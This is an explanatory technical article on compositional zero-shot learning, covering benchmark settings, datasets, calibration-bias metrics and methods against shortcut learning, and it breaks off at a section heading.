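# Recognising unseen attribute-object pairs in images: why classifiers fail and how feasibility priors help

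## The task, the datasets and the scores

Compositional zero-shot learning is a computer vision task in which a program learns from labelled photographs of some attribute-object pairs, such as "broken cup" and "old bridge", and must then name pairs for which it had no training photographs (hence "zero-shot"), such as "broken bridge". This is useful mainly because there are too many pairs to photograph and label. A hundred attributes and two hundred objects make 20,000 pairs, most of them rare. Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning*, use the example of a wrinkled envelope. A program that has learned from white envelopes and wrinkled paper should recognise one if it can apply what it learned about "wrinkled" from paper to envelopes, but in practice programs do this badly.

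An attribute here is a property or state, such as "wet", "broken" or "tiny"; many papers call all of these "states". A primitive is a single attribute or object. A pair joins one attribute to one object, and papers usually call it a composition. A pair is seen if the training set has labelled images of it, and unseen otherwise. Both primitives of an unseen pair appear in training, but only in other pairs.

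A grid of four attributes and four objects shows the situation:

| | dog | cup | bridge | tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **wet** | test only | training | training | training |
| **broken** | no images | training | test only | no images |
| **old** | training | test only | training | no images |
| **ripe** | no images | no images | no images | training |

Seven pairs are seen and nine are unseen. Only three of the unseen pairs appear in the test set. The other six have no images in the dataset, either because the pair makes no sense, like a ripe bridge, or because the dataset happens to lack an ordinary thing, like an old tomato.

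### Three test settings

The difficulty of the test depends on which answers the program may give. *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Mancini, Naeem and colleagues, 2021) sets out the options formally. Here, C is the set of all possible pairs, Cs is the set of seen pairs, and Ct is the set of candidate answers at test time.

- **Unseen pairs only.** Ct and Cs have no member in common. In the grid the program chooses among three answers: wet dog, broken bridge and old cup.
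- **Seen and unseen together.** Ct contains all of Cs and a fixed list of unseen pairs. The test includes new photographs of seen pairs as well as photographs of unseen ones, and the grid offers ten answers.
- **Open world.** Ct equals C. All sixteen cells are candidates, ripe bridge included.

The survey *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) classes the first two settings as closed world because the program receives the list of possible unseen pairs in both. Nearly all current closed-world results come from the setting that tests seen and unseen pairs together, and from here on "closed world" on its own means that setting. Older papers can use these terms differently. According to Purushwalkam and colleagues, Nagarajan and Grauman used "open world" for a test in which seen and unseen pairs are both possible answers but only photographs of unseen pairs count towards the score.

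On MIT-States, one of the standard datasets, the three settings have 400, 1,662 and 28,175 candidate answers. Mancini and colleagues point out that about 93% of the open-world candidates have no image in any part of the dataset. They call such candidates distractors because they never occur in the test set but a model can still predict them. Accuracy on unseen pairs falls steeply when distractors are added to the candidates.

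### Matching an image to a name

Most methods in this field compare vectors. A neural network, the image encoder, turns a photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, and a second function turns the name of a pair into a list of the same length. Each list is a vector called an embedding, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The goal of training is to make the arrow for a photograph point the same way as the arrow for its correct name.

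Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Computed for an image and a pair, the cosine is one kind of compatibility score, a number measuring how well the pair fits the image. Naeem, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Graph Embeddings for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, instead use u · v without dividing by the lengths. With either score, the program predicts the highest-scoring candidate.

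For training, a softmax turns the scores s into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(s(x, c) / T) / Σ exp(s(x, c′) / T)

The sum runs over all competing pairs c′. T is a temperature, and a small T exaggerates differences between scores. Suppose three pairs score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. At T = 0.05, the value Mancini and colleagues set for MIT-States, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.02, the value they set for UT-Zappos, the leading pair gets 92%. The cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct pair, so if the leading pair is correct, the loss is 0.41 at T = 0.05 and 0.09 at T = 0.02. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small on average. In the usual closed-world setup, the sum covers only seen pairs, so training never uses unseen pairs as either right or wrong answers.

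CLIP, the image-text model behind most recent methods, works by the same matching, but its encoders are already trained. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs to predict which texts belong with which images. To classify an image, CLIP embeds a written prompt for each candidate, takes the cosine similarity between each prompt embedding and the image embedding, divides by a temperature and applies a softmax. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the text encoder as a network that generates a classifier's weights from a description. This makes CLIP attractive for unseen pairs, because anyone can describe a pair that nobody has photographed. Nayak, Yu and Bach (2022), in *Learning to Compose Soft Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, use the template "a photo of [attribute] [object]",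 which gives prompts such as "a photo of young cat". They also warn that CLIP's web data may contain some of the "unseen" pairs, so with CLIP "unseen" means only that a pair is absent from the benchmark's training set.

### The three standard datasets

MIT-States contains images of everyday objects and scenes in various conditions, such as mossy highways and diced vegetables. UT-Zappos is a catalogue of shoes, with materials as attributes. C-GQA consists of regions cropped from ordinary photographs. The counts below come from Nayak and colleagues, and the last row is calculated from them by division.

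| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 115 | 16 | 413 |
| Objects | 245 | 12 | 674 |
| Possible pairs | 28,175 | 192 | 278,362 |
| Training pairs | 1,262 | 83 | 5,592 |
| Validation pairs (seen + unseen) | 300 + 300 | 15 + 15 | 1,252 + 1,040 |
| Test pairs (seen + unseen) | 400 + 400 | 18 + 18 | 888 + 923 |
| Training images | 30,338 | 22,998 | 26,920 |
| Validation images | 10,420 | 3,214 | 7,280 |
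| Test images | 12,995 | 2,914 | 5,098 |
| Training images per training pair | 24 | 277 | 4.8 |

Researchers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Purushwalkam and colleagues made the splits of MIT-States and UT-Zappos that the field now uses. Earlier splits had no validation set, and according to Naeem and colleagues, some papers using them tuned their models on the test images.

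The training set covers 43% of possible attribute-object pairs in UT-Zappos, with hundreds of images per pair, but only 4.5% in MIT-States and 2% in C-GQA. C-GQA also has fewer than three test images per pair on average. Many labels in MIT-States are wrong, and some attributes in UT-Zappos are hard to see. Naeem and colleagues mention leather and faux leather, which can't always be told apart in a photograph. They built C-GQA to avoid both problems, starting from GQA, a collection in which annotators had marked objects and their properties with boxes. They kept boxes with exactly one attribute, dropped those smaller than 112 by 112 pixels, and merged plurals and synonyms.

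Published counts for C-GQA disagree, most of all on the number of unseen validation pairs. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, give 1,252, while most other papers give 1,040. In the original dataset paper, Naeem and colleagues reported 453 attributes, 870 objects, 6,963 training pairs and a validation set of 1,173 seen and 1,368 unseen pairs. The official code page, ExplainableML's *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, has a notice that the dataset was later updated. The follow-up paper from the group that made C-GQA, *Learning Graph Embeddings for Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2021), lists 1,252 seen and 1,040 unseen validation pairs for the version now in use. Nayak and colleagues give the same figures, as does *WARM-CAT* (2026). So 1,040 is right, and Liu and colleagues' table has the count of seen pairs in the wrong row. *Learning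 Clustering-based Prototypes for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2025) also mixes the two versions, combining the new pair counts with the old 453 attributes and 870 objects in its text, while its table has 413 attributes and 674 objects. Recent papers agree that the test set has 923 unseen pairs.

MIT-States scores are easy to misread in a similar way. *WARM-CAT* reports results on a cleaned version of the dataset, marked with an asterisk, which has 141 attributes, 266 objects and 1,074 training pairs. Scores on this version can't be compared with scores on the original.

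### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

An accuracy figure for unseen pairs means little unless we know whether seen pairs were also allowed as answers. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) showed how much this matters in the simpler case where each class is a kind of animal. One standard method of the time recognised 51.1% of images from unseen classes when only unseen classes were candidates. When seen classes were added, that fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on seen classes hardly changed (78.5% to 77.9%). Another method's accuracy on unseen classes fell from 73.4% to 0.4%. The methods could still tell unseen classes apart, but they put nearly every image into a seen class, because the classifiers for seen classes had been trained without images of unseen classes as counterexamples and gave every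 image too high a score.

The remedy in that paper is to subtract a constant from the scores of all seen classes. Purushwalkam and colleagues brought it to attribute-object pairs in the equivalent form of a constant b added to the scores of all unseen pairs. This is the calibration bias:

prediction = the pair c with the highest value of s(x, c) + b · [c is unseen]

The bracket is 1 for an unseen pair and 0 for a seen one. With b very negative, only seen pairs can win. With b very large, only unseen pairs can. Evaluators sweep b from one extreme to the other and record, at each value, the accuracy on test images of seen pairs and the accuracy on test images of unseen pairs. The field reports four numbers from the sweep:

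- **S**, the best seen accuracy, which b = −∞ gives.
- **U**, the best unseen accuracy, which b = +∞ gives.
- **HM**, the highest harmonic mean 2su/(s + u), where s and u are the seen and unseen accuracy at one and the same bias.
- **AUC**, the area under the curve of unseen accuracy against seen accuracy.

Some papers reverse the signs. *MSCI* (2025), for instance, has S at +∞ and U at −∞, which would fit a constant added to the seen pairs. The four scores are the same under either convention.

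Because b = +∞ rules out every seen pair, U is the accuracy on the older test, which used only unseen pairs. The sweep runs from ordinary classification among seen pairs to this older test. Purushwalkam and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons were inconclusive because each paper had reported unseen accuracy at an unknown point along this curve. Under the full sweep, simple baselines did about as well as the methods that had supposedly overtaken them. Their results also show that S alone doesn't indicate how well a method recognises unseen pairs. On MIT-States, an older method called RedWine had the highest seen accuracy of those tested, 20.7%, at a setting where its unseen accuracy was zero.

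### A worked example

This example uses invented scores for eight test photographs from the grid above, four of seen pairs and four of unseen pairs, in the closed world with its ten candidates. For each photograph, only the scores of the best seen candidate and the best unseen candidate matter. The bias b shifts the scores of all unseen pairs equally, so it cannot change the order among them, only whether the best unseen candidate outscores the best seen one. That happens when b exceeds the gap, which is the best seen score minus the best unseen score.

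| Photograph | Best seen candidate | Best unseen candidate | Gap | Prediction is right when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old dog (seen) | old dog, 0.31 | wet dog, 0.22 | 0.09 | b < 0.09 |
| broken cup (seen) | broken cup, 0.30 | old cup, 0.24 | 0.06 | b < 0.06 |
| wet bridge (seen) | wet bridge, 0.28 | broken bridge, 0.27 | 0.01 | b < 0.01 |
| ripe tomato (seen) | wet tomato, 0.29 | wet dog, 0.15 | 0.14 | never |
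| wet dog (unseen) | old dog, 0.29 | wet dog, 0.27 | 0.02 | b > 0.02 |
| broken bridge (unseen) | old bridge, 0.30 | broken bridge, 0.26 | 0.04 | b > 0.04 |
| old cup (unseen) | broken cup, 0.31 | old cup, 0.24 | 0.07 | b > 0.07 |
| broken bridge, another photo (unseen) | wet bridge, 0.28 | wet dog, 0.20 | 0.08 | never |

Three values of the bias give:

| b | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Harmonic mean | Accuracy on all eight |
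|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |

With no bias, the program never predicts an unseen pair, although it ranks the right answer first among the unseen candidates for three of the four photographs of unseen pairs. The last column looks like a fair summary only because the test has equal numbers of photographs of seen and unseen pairs. If nine photographs in ten showed seen pairs, accuracy over all photographs would be 67.5% at b = 0 and 50% at b = 0.05, so choosing b by overall accuracy would favour the setting that never recognises an unseen pair.

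Sweeping b through every value gives S = 75%, U = 75% and a best harmonic mean of 50%. The AUC is the area under the curve of the highest unseen accuracy available at each level of seen accuracy. That unseen accuracy is 75% for seen accuracies up to 25%, 50% for those above 25% and up to 50%, and zero for those above 50% and up to 75%. The AUC is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0 = 0.3125, which papers would report as 31.25. The AUC can never exceed S × U, here 56.25%, which is one reason published AUCs are so small compared with the accuracies they come from.

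### S and U belong to different settings of the bias

Raising b can only turn right answers wrong for photographs of seen pairs and wrong answers right for photographs of unseen pairs. The program reaches S only if b is below the gaps of all the seen-pair photographs it can get right, and U only if b is above the gaps of all the unseen-pair photographs it can get right. One bias could achieve both only if the two groups of gaps did not overlap, so that the scores could be used to separate seen pairs from unseen ones cleanly. Chao and colleagues point out that, with this gap as a measure of novelty, the bias rule is the same as a detector that first decides whether a photograph shows a seen or an unseen pair and then classifies within the chosen group.

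In real data the gaps overlap heavily, so no single bias gives both the best seen accuracy (S) and the best unseen accuracy (U). Liu and colleagues report both these maxima and the accuracies at the bias with the best harmonic mean (HM). In the closed world on MIT-States, S is 51.4% and U is 55.4%. At the bias with the best HM, the program gets 38.2% of seen and 44.2% of unseen photographs right, for an HM of 40.9%. Treating S and U as the accuracies of one working system would therefore overstate seen accuracy by 13 points and unseen accuracy by 11. If one bias achieved both maxima, the HM would be about 53%. On UT-Zappos, unseen accuracy falls further, from 77.8% to 57.9%, while seen accuracy falls from 67.7% to 58.2%.

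Comparing S with U can mislead because the two scores come from lists of different lengths. On UT-Zappos, S is based on choosing among 83 pairs and U on choosing among 18. Nayak and colleagues tested CLIP without training it on the benchmark, so the split into seen and unseen pairs had no effect on its weights, yet S was 15.8% and U was 49.1%. The shorter list probably explains most of that difference. List length also explains why U falls in the open world while S hardly changes, since the list of unseen pairs grows but the seen pairs stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' results on MIT-States, S is 51.4% in both settings.

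Two evaluation practices affect the scores in opposite directions. Evaluators find the best harmonic mean by trying different values of the bias b on the test images themselves. A deployed system would have to fix b beforehand, for instance on validation images, so the reported HM is somewhat too high. The benchmarks also give each photograph a single correct label, even when several would be true, which lowers the scores. Naeem and colleagues show a cat whose size, fur and age all appear among their model's top three answers, but only the answer about the fur counts. Purushwalkam and colleagues measured how much this might matter by accepting a prediction if the right pair came anywhere in the top three, which raised their AUC on MIT-States from 2.9 to 11.5. Some of that rise comes from allowing more guesses, which would raise scores on any test, but Purushwalkam and colleagues too attribute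 the low scores on MIT-States partly to photographs that several pairs describe equally well.

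## Shortcut learning: how the training pairings mislead a classifier

If nearly every tomato in a training set is red, a classifier can label their colour correctly by recognising the object, without using colour. The object is then a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in training but stops doing so when the pairings change. A classifier that relies only on this shortcut will also label green and yellow tomatoes as red.

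Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" to mean the whole decision rule rather than the cue. In their account, a shortcut gives right answers on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails on images that differ from them systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Three rules fitted the training images, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and the images don't show which one people intended. A test set split off at random from the same images doesn't help,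 since all three rules fit it too.

A test on unseen pairs changes the pairings by design, so it can expose shortcuts that an ordinary test misses.

### Tomatoes and cars

Take a training set of 195 photographs with two objects and two colours:

| | red | blue |
|---|---|---|
| **tomato** | 95 | 0 |
| **car** | 5 | 95 |

A program that calls every tomato red and every car blue gets the colour right in 190 of the 195 photographs (97.4%), but it is always wrong about the colour of a blue tomato.

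This rule has a low training error, so training does little to correct it. Suppose the program gives each colour the probability it has in training for that object, so "red" gets 100% for a tomato and 5% for a car. Its average cross-entropy loss is then 0.10. A program that ignores the photograph and always gives "red" 51% has a loss of 0.69. Recognising the object therefore removes 85% of the loss without any use of colour. All of the remaining loss comes from the cars, so training on the tomatoes does not push the network to respond to colour.

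Perfect training accuracy wouldn't show that a network had learned the intended rule either. A network could learn to use colour for cars and still call every tomato red. That rule would be right on all 195 training photographs but would mislabel every blue tomato.

The shortcut also works in the other direction, from colour to object. A program that calls every red thing a tomato and every blue thing a car names the object correctly in 190 of the 195 photographs, but it calls a blue tomato a car. Which of the two rules a network learns probably depends on whether colour or object is easier to learn from the images.

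### What changes between training and test

Bayes' rule separates the part of the problem that changes from the part that stays the same:

p(a, o | x) ∝ p(x | a, o) · p(a, o)

Here x is the image, a the attribute and o the object. The factor p(x | a, o) describes what photographs of a pair look like, and p(a, o) is how often the pair occurs. A blue tomato looks the same whether or not the training set has one, but its frequency goes from zero in training to above zero at test. The classifier fails because the link between attribute and object, p(a | o), changes while the appearance of each pair stays the same.

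The cross-entropy loss pushes a network's outputs towards the probabilities that hold in the training set, although the network doesn't compute this formula. Suppose a red car is ten times as likely as a blue one to produce a particular badly lit photograph. With 5 red cars for every 95 blue ones in training, the odds of red against blue are 10 × 5/95, or 0.53, so "blue" wins with a probability of 66%. If red and blue cars were equally common at test, "red" should win with a probability of 91%. The blue tomato has a training frequency of zero, which no amount of visual evidence can outweigh.

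### Two other causes of error

Shortcut learning is a separate problem from the general preference for seen pairs, which the calibration bias offsets. If the candidates include the unseen pairs blue tomato and green tomato, the bias can stop the network from choosing the seen pair red tomato. But if the network ignores the colour of tomatoes, the bias can't help it choose between blue and green. In practice the two problems overlap, because a shortcut's wrong answer is usually a seen pair, which a large enough bias rules out.

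With only five photographs of red cars, a network may get a poor idea of what red cars look like. More photographs would help with that, but they wouldn't weaken the shortcut if the proportions stayed the same. With 950 red tomatoes, 50 red cars and 950 blue cars, guessing the colour from the object is still right 97.4% of the time. Balancing the numbers of red and blue cars would weaken the shortcut for cars but not for tomatoes, since every tomato in the set would still be red.

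### Attribute and object as causes of the image

Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020), in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, built a method on the idea that one factor stays stable while the other changes. They treat the attribute and the object as causes of the image. Each produces its own "core features", φa for the attribute and φo for the object, which together produce the image. Certain attributes and objects also tend to occur together in the data because of a confounder, something outside the image that influences both. In their example, European swans are white and Australian ones black, so photographs collected in Europe tie "swan" to "white", although swans need not be white.

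In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what normally influences it. Atzmon and colleagues treat a photograph of an unseen pair as the result of an intervention that sets the attribute to, say, purple and the object to cauliflower. Their model recognises the pair by finding the intervention that most probably produced the image. It does this by choosing the pair with the highest p(x | a, o), without using the pair's frequency, p(a, o).

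The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the same stability doesn't hold when we condition on only the attribute or only the object. In the tomato-car set, 95 of the 100 red things are tomatoes, so p(x | red) mostly describes tomatoes, and it changes when red cars become common.

To score a pair, the method estimates both sets of core features from the image and adds up three distances:

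L(a, o) = ‖φ̂a − ha‖²/σa² + ‖φ̂o − ho‖²/σo² + ‖x − g(ha, ho)‖²/σx²

The estimates are φ̂a and φ̂o. The vectors ha and ho are learned prototypes of the attribute and the object. The function g predicts an image's features from the two prototypes, and the σ terms weight the distances. The classifier chooses the pair with the smallest total.

A network that estimates φ̂a from the whole image can easily let information about the object leak in. The causal graph implies that the true core features have no such leak, and Atzmon and colleagues turned this into penalties on four kinds of dependence:

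- between the attribute features and the object label, among images with the same attribute;
- between the object features and the attribute label, among images with the same object;
- between the two sets of features, among images with the same attribute;
- between the two sets of features, among images with the same object.

They measure dependence with the linear form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the sum of the squared covariances between two sets of numbers. For example, in four photographs of red things, two of tomatoes and two of cars, a single attribute feature might be 0.9 for the tomatoes and 0.5 for the cars. Its covariance with an object code of 1 for tomato and 0 for car is then 0.13, and the penalty is 0.018. If the feature is 0.7 for all four, the penalty is zero, so training favours a "red" feature that has the same value on tomatoes and cars.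 The linear form detects only linear dependence, so a zero penalty doesn't prove that the features are independent.

The penalties also have no effect when an object's attribute never varies in training. Every tomato in the example is red, so the tomatoes' object features can't covary with colour, and the penalty is zero whatever the network learns. The network can therefore still use redness to recognise tomatoes.

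### The AO-CLEVr experiment

To test the method on clean data, Atzmon and colleagues generated AO-CLEVr, a set of computer-rendered images that each show one object. Eight colours and three shapes (sphere, cube and cylinder) make 24 pairs, with 7,500 images each. Size, material, position and lighting vary at random. The researchers held out between 20% and 70% of the pairs as unseen. For each proportion, they drew three random splits and trained each model from three random starting points.

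These results are for a split with half of the pairs unseen. In the first three numeric columns, the candidates include both seen and unseen pairs and there is no calibration bias, so the values are not the S, U and HM of the usual sweep. In the last column, the candidates are only the unseen pairs.

| Method | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Harmonic mean | Unseen accuracy, unseen candidates only |
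|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attribute and object classifiers | 84.5% | 18.9% | 30.3% | 61.6% |
| The same, with independence penalties | 82.1% | 38.3% | 52.1% | 65.4% |
| Purushwalkam and colleagues' modular networks | 84.7% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Nagarajan and Grauman's attribute operators | 67.7% | 46.3% | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Full causal model | 83.8% | 47.1% | 59.8% | 71.6% |

A shortage of training images can't explain the 18.9%, because every seen pair has thousands. The penalties doubled that figure but lowered performance on seen pairs by about two points. A small loss is expected, because the correlations that the penalties remove are helpful on seen pairs.

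It is less clear how much of the gain comes from breaking a shortcut. The penalties added 19 points when seen pairs were competing, but when they were not, the gain was under 4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing between seen and unseen pairs, where a simple calibration bias would also have helped. Results on UT-Zappos, the shoe dataset, are consistent with this. With no bias, the causal model had a harmonic mean of 31.8%, against 16.4% for the modular networks. When the bias was varied over its full range, the modular networks did slightly better, with an AUC of 24.6 against 23.3. The penalties raised the causal model's AUC by only about a point, from 22.2.

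The main AO-CLEVr results are also somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters tuned the models on the same unseen pairs that they tested. They also ran a stricter version with different unseen pairs for tuning and testing. In its hardest setting, the causal model lost most of its accuracy, recognising 15.7% of images of unseen pairs, but it still beat a standard embedding method, which recognised 9.1%.

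The causal model's mistakes on unseen pairs suggest that it more often gets the harder-to-recognise primitive wrong. On AO-CLEVr, where colours are easy to recognise, 82% of the mistakes had the right colour and the wrong shape. On UT-Zappos, where the attributes are materials that can be hard to tell apart, 53% had the right object and the wrong attribute, and only 14% had the reverse.

AO-CLEVr is now mainly of historical interest. In *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on an easier split with 16 training pairs, using a full sweep of the bias. A plain embedding method had a harmonic mean of 92.3%, and their own method reached 95.1%. Separate attribute and object classifiers were still well behind, at 71.3%.

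### Training for features that stay stable

The method in that paper, invariance training, borrows from domain generalisation, in which a program might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings and then be tested on sketches. Zhang, Liang and colleagues treat each object as a domain for recognising attributes, and each attribute as a domain for recognising objects. A program that can recognise "peeled" on bananas should then recognise it on potatoes too.

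Training uses three images at a time, for instance a peeled banana, a peeled potato and a mashed banana. The peeled banana and the peeled potato share an attribute, so they serve to train the attribute classifier, in two steps:

1. **Masking channels.** A channel is one number in the list that describes the image. For each channel, the method calculates how strongly a small change in it would affect the score for "peeled", once for the banana and once for the potato. Channels where the two effects differ most probably carry information about the object. The method sets them to zero and trains the classifier on the rest.
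2. **Matching gradients.** A gradient is the direction in which training would adjust the classifier's weights to reduce its error. The method penalises the distance between the gradient for the banana and the gradient for the potato, which favours adjustments that help with both.

The object classifier learns in the same way from the peeled banana and the mashed banana. To make a prediction, the program adds the scores from these separate classifiers to an ordinary compatibility score for the whole pair.

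On UT-Zappos the parts contributed as follows:

| Training | S | U | HM | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images to whole pairs | 58.4 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Plus separate attribute and object classifiers | 57.0 | 63.4 | 44.2 | 28.8 |
| Plus masking only | 55.9 | 65.5 | 45.3 | 29.8 |
| Plus gradient matching only | 56.6 | 64.4 | 46.1 | 30.0 |
| Plus both | 56.9 | 65.5 | 46.2 | 30.6 |

These scores come from the full sweep, so a shift in the general preference for seen pairs can't explain the gains. They are therefore better evidence than the AO-CLEVr results that the methods reduce shortcut learning, although the effect is small. Masking and gradient matching together add 2.0 points to HM and 1.8 to AUC.

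Too much invariance can also hurt performance. On UT-Zappos, masking a sixth of the channels gave the best results. Masking half lowered the AUC to 28.5, below the 30.0 that gradient matching achieved with no masking. Some of the differences between leather on a boot and leather on a sandal are evidently useful for recognising leather.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limitation, which is that it has trouble with a primitive that occurs in only one training pair. In the tomato-car set, "tomato" and "blue", which make up the missing pair, each occur in only one training pair. Only "red" and "car" occur in two pairs and allow a comparison.

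Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied a related idea to CLIP in *Graph-guided Cross-composition Feature Disentanglement for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*. They inserted small trainable modules into CLIP's frozen image and text encoders, fed in several pairs that share a primitive, and constrained the features of that primitive to hold across all of them.

### Synthesising the missing pairs

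Another way to break the correlation is to add examples of the pairs that the training set lacks. The classifier works on feature vectors, so these examples can be feature vectors instead of realistic photographs of, say, blue tomatoes.

*Learning by Imagining* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) calls its version debiased feature augmentation, or DeFA. It uses CLIP's image encoder to extract an attribute vector and an object vector from every training image. A small fusion network then learns to turn the two vectors back into the vector of the whole pair, with real images of seen pairs providing the correct answers. The method then combines every attribute vector in a batch of images with every object vector. A red tomato and a blue car, for example, also yield synthetic vectors for a red car and a blue tomato, and the classifier trains on all of them.

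The method gives more weight to synthetic examples of rare pairs. The weight of a pair with K training images is proportional to

1 / (K + 1)^ρ

scaled so that the average weight over all pairs is 1. With ρ = 0.5, the value in the paper, the weights in the tomato-car set would be 0.25 for red tomatoes and for blue cars, 1.01 for red cars and 2.48 for blue tomatoes. A synthetic blue tomato would count about ten times as much as a synthetic red one. The full formula mixes in similar weights for single attributes and objects.

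Removing one part of the method at a time gave these closed-world results on UT-Zappos:

| Version | S | U | HM | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without DeFA | 67.2 | 72.3 | 52.0 | 41.2 |
| Without the check against real images | 65.7 | 71.9 | 54.8 | 40.5 |
| Without training on rebuilt vectors of the original pairs | 64.4 | 71.3 | 55.1 | 40.6 |
| Without training on crossed pairs | 66.7 | 74.7 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
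| Adding the two vectors instead of using the fusion network | 67.7 | 71.7 | 53.4 | 40.0 |
| Full method | 67.9 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 46.1 |

The full method improves on the baseline by 6.6 points of HM and 4.9 of AUC. But training on crossed pairs, the part that supplies missing pairs, accounts for only 3.0 points of AUC. Removing the training on rebuilt vectors of pairs already in the dataset lowers AUC by more, 5.5 points. Poor synthetic vectors also seem to do harm. Removing either the fusion network or the check against real images makes AUC lower than it is with no augmentation.

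No version in this comparison removes only the frequency weights, so we can't tell from the results whether the "debiasing" in the method's name contributes anything. Zhang, Jing and colleagues do report that accuracy on the least frequent 80% of training categories rose from 21.1% to 32.8%, which is good evidence of progress on scarcity, a different problem from shortcuts. Seen accuracy also rose slightly, whereas it usually falls with methods that mainly remove a useful correlation.

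*Shift by Analogy*, the November 2026 method from Liu and colleagues, builds a stand-in for a missing pair by arithmetic. For a blue tomato, it could start from the red tomato, subtract the red car and add the blue car. It applies this sum to the offsets between each pair's image features and text features, then refines the result with a learned step. During training it leaves each target pair out of its own calculation, so it is trained on pairs that have real images. The five red cars in the tomato-car set become essential, because without them no object appears in both colours.

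### Object shortcuts in video

The most direct demonstration of a shortcut between two primitives comes from video. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied programs that name an action as a verb and an object, such as "opening a drawer", and must recognise combinations absent from training. They suspected that these programs infer the verb from the object. An object is often recognisable from a single frame, while telling opening from closing takes several frames in the right order. When they trained a network from scratch on all 100 combinations of ten verbs and ten objects, it learned the objects faster and more accurately than the verbs.

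They then built an extreme version of the tomato-car set, with four verbs and four objects. Each verb appeared in 40 training videos, always with the same object. The test included the other twelve combinations. On those, a model based on CLIP recognised the objects well, but its verb accuracy fell below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that had not learned the verbs would score around 25%, so something was steering this one towards wrong answers, and in this design the object is the obvious candidate. A network without pretraining behaved the same way, so CLIP's pretraining can't be the sole cause.

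For ordinary datasets, Ahn and colleagues introduced two measures. False seen prediction is the share of errors on unseen combinations in which the model answers with a seen one. False co-occurrence prediction is the share in which it answers with a particularly frequent one. In C2C, a leading earlier method, false seen prediction rose from 53% to 63% during training on Sth-com, a dataset of everyday actions, and false co-occurrence prediction rose from 26% to 29%. These measures can't fully separate a shortcut from a general preference for seen combinations, but individual errors suggest a shortcut. "Closing a drawer" was unseen, and 31 of C2C's 60 errors on it were "opening a drawer", the most common action with drawers in training. C2C also produced almost the same verb features for a video played forwards and backwards (cosine similarity 0.92).

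The remedy in the paper, called RCORE, adds two regularisers, which are extra terms or steps in training that discourage unwanted solutions:

- **Against frequent combinations.** The method pastes a still image of a different object into the moving parts of a video, which creates a combination absent from training. It then requires the new combination to outscore frequent seen combinations that share its verb or its object.
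- **For the order of frames.** The method pushes the verb features of a reversed video away from those of the original, and penalises confident verb predictions when the frames are in random order.

On the validation set, the frame-order regulariser alone raised accuracy on unseen combinations by 3.8 points and verb accuracy on them by 3.5. The regulariser against frequent combinations raised unseen accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered seen accuracy by 4.2. Together they raised unseen accuracy by 5.0 points. False seen prediction fell from 47% to 44% over training instead of rising, and the similarity between forward and reversed videos dropped to −0.79.

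The test results, in the open world and with no calibration bias, were as follows:

| Dataset and method | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Verb accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com, C2C | 46.3% | 30.1% | 54.4% |
| Sth-com, RCORE | 45.0% | 33.9% | 59.0% |
| EK100-com (kitchen videos), C2C | 42.7% | 21.6% | 49.6% |
| EK100-com, RCORE | 39.7% | 28.4% | 54.3% |

As with AO-CLEVr, the advantage is smaller when the comparison includes a calibration bias. In the closed world with the usual bias sweep, RCORE's harmonic mean on Sth-com was 43.2%, against 42.8% for C2C, and its AUC was 25.3, against 23.8. The change from open to closed world may account for part of the reduction in the advantage.

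This study concerns verbs and objects in video, so it supports the case for shortcuts in photographs only by analogy. It relies on verbs being harder to recognise than objects, because a verb takes several frames and an object only one. Attributes in photographs have no such fixed disadvantage. A colour may be easier to recognise than the object that has it, and a material harder, so a classifier may infer the attribute from the object or the object from the attribute. Photographs also have no equivalent of playing a video backwards, which let the frame-order regulariser directly change the verb without changing the object.

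## Contextual dependence: how an object changes the look of an attribute

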